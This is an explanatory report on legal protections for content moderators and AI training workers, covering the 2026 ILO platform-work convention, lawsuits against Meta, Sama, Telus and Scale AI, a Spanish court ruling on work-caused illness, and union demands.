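The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, adopted a convention on platform work on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labor standards for gig work.

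The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to prevent occupational diseases and "any other injuries to digital platform workers' health." It does not mention mental health or psychosocial risk, but this wording is broad enough to include psychological illness. The duty covers self-employed workers as well as employees. Countries may adapt the protection to a worker's status, but De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that they may not use status to deny it altogether. A country can still exclude "limited categories" of workers if it faces substantial problems and consults employers and unions first.

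Workers also gain a right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, without "undue consequences." De Stefano's examples include an online worker exposed to harmful content. The right would suit a rater who opens a video of a killing and starts to panic. It is less useful to someone whose sleep has slowly worsened over a year, because there may be no single task that poses an imminent danger. The convention also leaves open whether losing the pay for an unfinished task is an undue consequence, and many crowdworkers could afford to stop only if they kept that pay.

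The convention guarantees little compensation to self-employed workers. Platform workers must get social security on terms no worse than those for other workers of the same status, so a country with no injury insurance for self-employed people need not provide it to self-employed raters. The law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply, but national laws and international agreements can provide otherwise.

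Some content workers may not count as platform workers, because the definition covers only businesses that use automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate work. An outsourcing firm whose managers assign shifts in an office might fall outside it, unless the firm supplies workers to a platform as part of a subcontracting chain.

The convention binds only the countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) explains that the convention serves as policy guidance until it takes effect.

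### Facebook's $52 million settlement

Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle an American lawsuit by content moderators and provide mental health treatment, according to the NZ Herald. This is the largest known payment to content moderators. The moderators worked for contractors but argued that Facebook was responsible because it controlled how they did the job. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the work had made them ill.

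The settlement covered about 11,250 people in four states, or roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was to get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more, up to $50,000 in some cases. Paying everyone a minimum sum avoided thousands of disputes about whether the work had caused a person's illness. Moderators who had stayed well therefore received money too, while someone who had been ill for years could receive less than they had lost in wages and spent on treatment.

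Facebook also agreed to make counseling easier to get, mute videos by default and show them in black and white. The Flinders University experiments later found no clear benefit from grayscale, although they used still pictures. A settlement can require a company to adopt a safeguard before anyone has properly tested it, and moderators may then have to work with it for years.

The settlement applied only in the United States. Moderators in Ireland have brought their own claims for alleged PTSD, as the NZ Herald notes.

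### Arbitration and the Scale AI lawsuits

Many American workers sign contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. Two people hired by the contractor Telus International to moderate TikTok filed a proposed class action alleging psychological harm, but a court sent the dispute to arbitration (Leagle, *Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration*). Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*, which may cover the same litigation, reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria ordered a former moderator to arbitrate with the contractor she had worked for.

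These rulings decide where a dispute is heard and leave open whether the work caused harm. Arbitration may be quicker than a trial, but it is usually private, and workers often have to bring separate claims. Other moderators therefore learn little from the result, even when a worker wins.

The lawsuit closest to AI training is *Schuster v. Scale AI*. *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that contract workers filed it in a federal court in California on January 17, 2025, against Scale AI and two related companies, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI. They allege negligence, unsafe conditions and inaccurate descriptions of the work. According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, the six plaintiffs want to represent a larger class.

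The workers say they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence. Some describe hours-long conversations in which the model kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an article by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm for employers, reports that they claim to have developed PTSD, depression and anxiety. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal," the harm people may suffer when an organization they depend on fails to protect them.

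Scale AI replied that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out and offers wellness resources. The workers say the warnings and support were inadequate. Both could be partly right, since a general warning may not prepare someone for hours of conversation about murder. No court has publicly decided whether the allegations are true, or whether moral injury and institutional betrayal add anything to an ordinary negligence claim. Epstein Becker Green still advises employers to warn workers, let them opt out and provide treatment, which suggests it takes the legal risk seriously.

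Another suit against Scale AI has led to a proposed settlement, but over wages. Steve McKinney, a former worker, argued that the company had wrongly treated its data workers as independent contractors. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that a court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement. It covers people who worked for Scale or two related firms while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale denied liability, and the settlement does not decide whether these workers were employees.

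California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- The worker is free from its control.
- The work is outside its usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

A company that sells labeled data would struggle to prove that labeling is outside its usual business.

Being reclassified as an employee could have a drawback for a contractor with a psychological injury. Employees can claim from injury insurance without proving negligence, but they generally cannot also sue their employer for damages. Contractors can sue but do not have this insurance. Employees can sue, however, if the employer failed to buy the required insurance, as may happen when a company has treated its whole workforce as contractors.

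### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

In Kenya, moderators argue that Meta was their employer, which Meta has repeatedly denied. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi, filed the first case on May 10, 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* summarizes his claims that misleading advertisements hid the nature of the job, that the job amounted to forced labor and human trafficking, and that Sama fired him after he tried to form a union. Doctors diagnosed him with PTSD, severe depression and anxiety.

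A former Sama moderator is seeking compensation for current and former staff. He also wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees. Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing" and said it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta said it had never employed him. His lawyers reply that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because moderators used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their productivity.

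A second group sued in March 2023, after Sama declared about 260 moderators redundant. They say they lost their jobs for organizing a union and that the next contractor, Majorel, blacklisted them. News reports put the group at 184 to 187 people. By 2024 they were seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Their claim comes to about $8.6 million each.

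The moderators have won several early rulings. In February 2023 the labor court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. That June, Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer," in the words of Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* adds that the judge restored their jobs and ordered Meta to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care." Foxglove, which supports the moderators, thought the ruling could change outsourcing worldwide. But the ruling was interim, meant to protect the moderators until trial, and the court can still reach a different conclusion about who employed them.

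Meta did not pay the wages the court had ordered, and the moderators asked a judge to find it in contempt. In December 2023 Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi refused, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, as Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports. The two sides had agreed to mediation that August, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, but the mediation did not end the dispute.

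In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company based abroad. This may be the most useful result so far for people in other countries who moderate for foreign companies, because a contractor can close an office or run out of money, while the client can usually still pay.

The cases have moved slowly since then. In April 2026, the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about a sworn statement she had made for the company. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that people who had made statements for Sama and the safety authorities must also appear. The court refused Sama's request to dismiss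 Motaung's amended petition.

The court had not yet held the main hearing at that point, four years after Motaung sued. It has not decided whether Meta or Sama caused anyone's illness. Psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya's diagnoses give the moderators medical evidence of both illness and cause, but the companies can still challenge it.

### The 2026 claim by 30 former workers

A newer Kenyan case includes people who trained AI. Thirty former workers are suing Meta and Sama over material they say they had to review, transcribe and label, some of it from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes the evidence of a man called MAE in the court papers. He alleges that on his first day of these tasks everything on his screen was sexual, though this was not in his job description. He says that when he protested, he received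 an NDA to sign.

MAE says that the material included sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18. Workers on a "live AI" project for the glasses allegedly saw bombings, gunfights and strangling in real time. Another claimant filed documents about working hours. An early schedule had seven hours of work, with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. By January 2026, the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. If the documents are genuine, they are stronger evidence of the shifts than anyone's memory, but they do not show how much of that time workers spent on disturbing material.

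The claimants want the court to declare their nondisclosure agreements void. According to MAE, the agreement bars workers from discussing the job even after they leave, and an exit form filed with the court requires five years of silence. The claimants gave the court links to about a dozen examples as evidence of what they had seen. Most workers could not do the same without keeping confidential material. The companies presumably have much better evidence in their task logs, which could show exactly what each person viewed and for how long.

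MAE lost his job on April 30, 2026, and alleges that this was meant to frustrate the workers' complaints. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports Sama's explanation that it had tried and failed to keep the work. Laying off 1,108 people is hard to explain as a way to punish 30. But retaliation is still possible if Meta left because details of the project had leaked.

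Reports of the claim are inconsistent. Muthoni reports a claim of 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), or 100 million for each worker, but that would total 3 billion for 30 workers. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, attributes the 3.6 billion to almost 190 moderators, perhaps confusing this case with the earlier one. Odongo also presents Kanyanya's diagnoses alongside the new allegations. Those diagnoses concern people who moderated Facebook between 2019 and 2023, so the 30 workers will probably need their own medical evidence.

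Sama did not answer Odongo's questions. In the earlier case, Meta, Sama and Majorel denied the claims and said that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. As of August and September 2026, no court had ruled on the new claims.

### A Spanish ruling on cause

In January 2024, a labor court in Barcelona went further than the Kenyan and American courts by ruling that a moderator's work had caused his illness. The man had reviewed violent material for Meta through a local subsidiary of Telus and had been on sick leave with panic attacks and a severe fear of death. The social security authorities had treated this as an ordinary illness. The court classified it as a work accident, a category that in Spain can include illnesses that develop slowly.

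Under Spanish law, an illness that is not on the official list of occupational diseases counts as work-related only if the work was its exclusive cause. The court found that this demanding test was met, which makes the ruling stronger evidence than a settlement. But the ruling concerned one man's medical history and cannot show how many of his colleagues became ill for the same reason. Classifying his illness as work-related entitled him to better sick pay. It did not require proof that his employer had been negligent, so damages for negligence would be a separate matter.

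The man was an employee in the country where he sued, had medical records and had access to public insurance. A self-employed rater's claim in Spain might fail because the rater is not an employee, and a moderator doing the same work in Kenya could not use the Spanish scheme.

Another Barcelona case challenges job cuts at Telus, which laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. Telus cited the loss of the contract, much as Sama did in Nairobi, and agreed a package with the main unions. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the redundancies. FIST alleges that Telus was retaliating because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination.

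### Union demands and employers' objections

UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, wants rules that would apply before anyone needs a lawyer. OSHwiki lists its eight demands:

1. Limits on exposure.
2. Realistic quotas.
3. Mandatory trauma training.
4. Accessible counseling.
5. Stable jobs and living wages.
6. Joint health and safety committees.
7. Better protection for migrant workers.
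8. The right to organize and bargain collectively.

Several of these address problems that moderators in Africa described, such as expired work permits and managers who ignored counselors' recommendations. A safety committee could be especially useful because its members could notice a new type of task and object to it long before researchers had studied its effects.

In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work distances itself.

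Meta has mainly objected that it neither employed the Kenyan moderators nor was registered in Kenya. Sama's objections have concerned pay and its relationship with Meta. When it dismissed Motaung, it accused him of putting that relationship at "great risk." Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more than local rates would "distort local labor markets." The Kenyan moderators allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues abroad earned $18 to $20.

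Janah's concern may be a reason for caution about matching American wages, but it doesn't explain poor medical cover, since better insurance would not have drawn many teachers or nurses away from their jobs. The moderators said in court papers that their cover was worth about 50,000 shillings (roughly $390). Without better insurance, an injured moderator may be unable to afford the diagnosis that a court requires.

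### Red-teamers, attachment and model status

None of these laws or judgments deals specifically with red-teaming, attachment to a model or confusion about what a model is, but general duties can still apply. An employer in the EU has to assess the risks of red-teaming as it would those of any other job. It would find it hard to claim that these risks were unknown, because AI developers' own researchers have published papers about them.

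The Scale AI case is the closest to red-teaming because the workers complain about conversations they had to hold as well as material they had to read. If the court accepts moral injury as a separate harm, red-teamers who feel guilty about what they wrote would have a precedent to cite. Otherwise they would probably need a recognized diagnosis, and if the scenes were fictional, depression or anxiety might be easier to establish than PTSD.

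A worker who became attached to a model would have even more trouble getting compensation. Attachment is not an illness, and if the worker also used chatbots at home, it would be hard to prove that the job caused the attachment. Evidence that a supervisor required long, intimate conversations and ignored signs of dependence would help the claim.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule protects customers, and it would not have required New Media Services to tell Michael Geoffrey Asia whether his customers thought he was an AI, or whether his messages were being used to train one.

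The ILO convention's rule on harassment is also hard to apply when a chatbot insults a red-teamer. The rule covers online abuse by clients and customers, so it could protect a chat operator who works through a platform from a customer's threats. But a chatbot is neither a client nor a customer, and the red-teamer has usually prompted the insult as part of the job.
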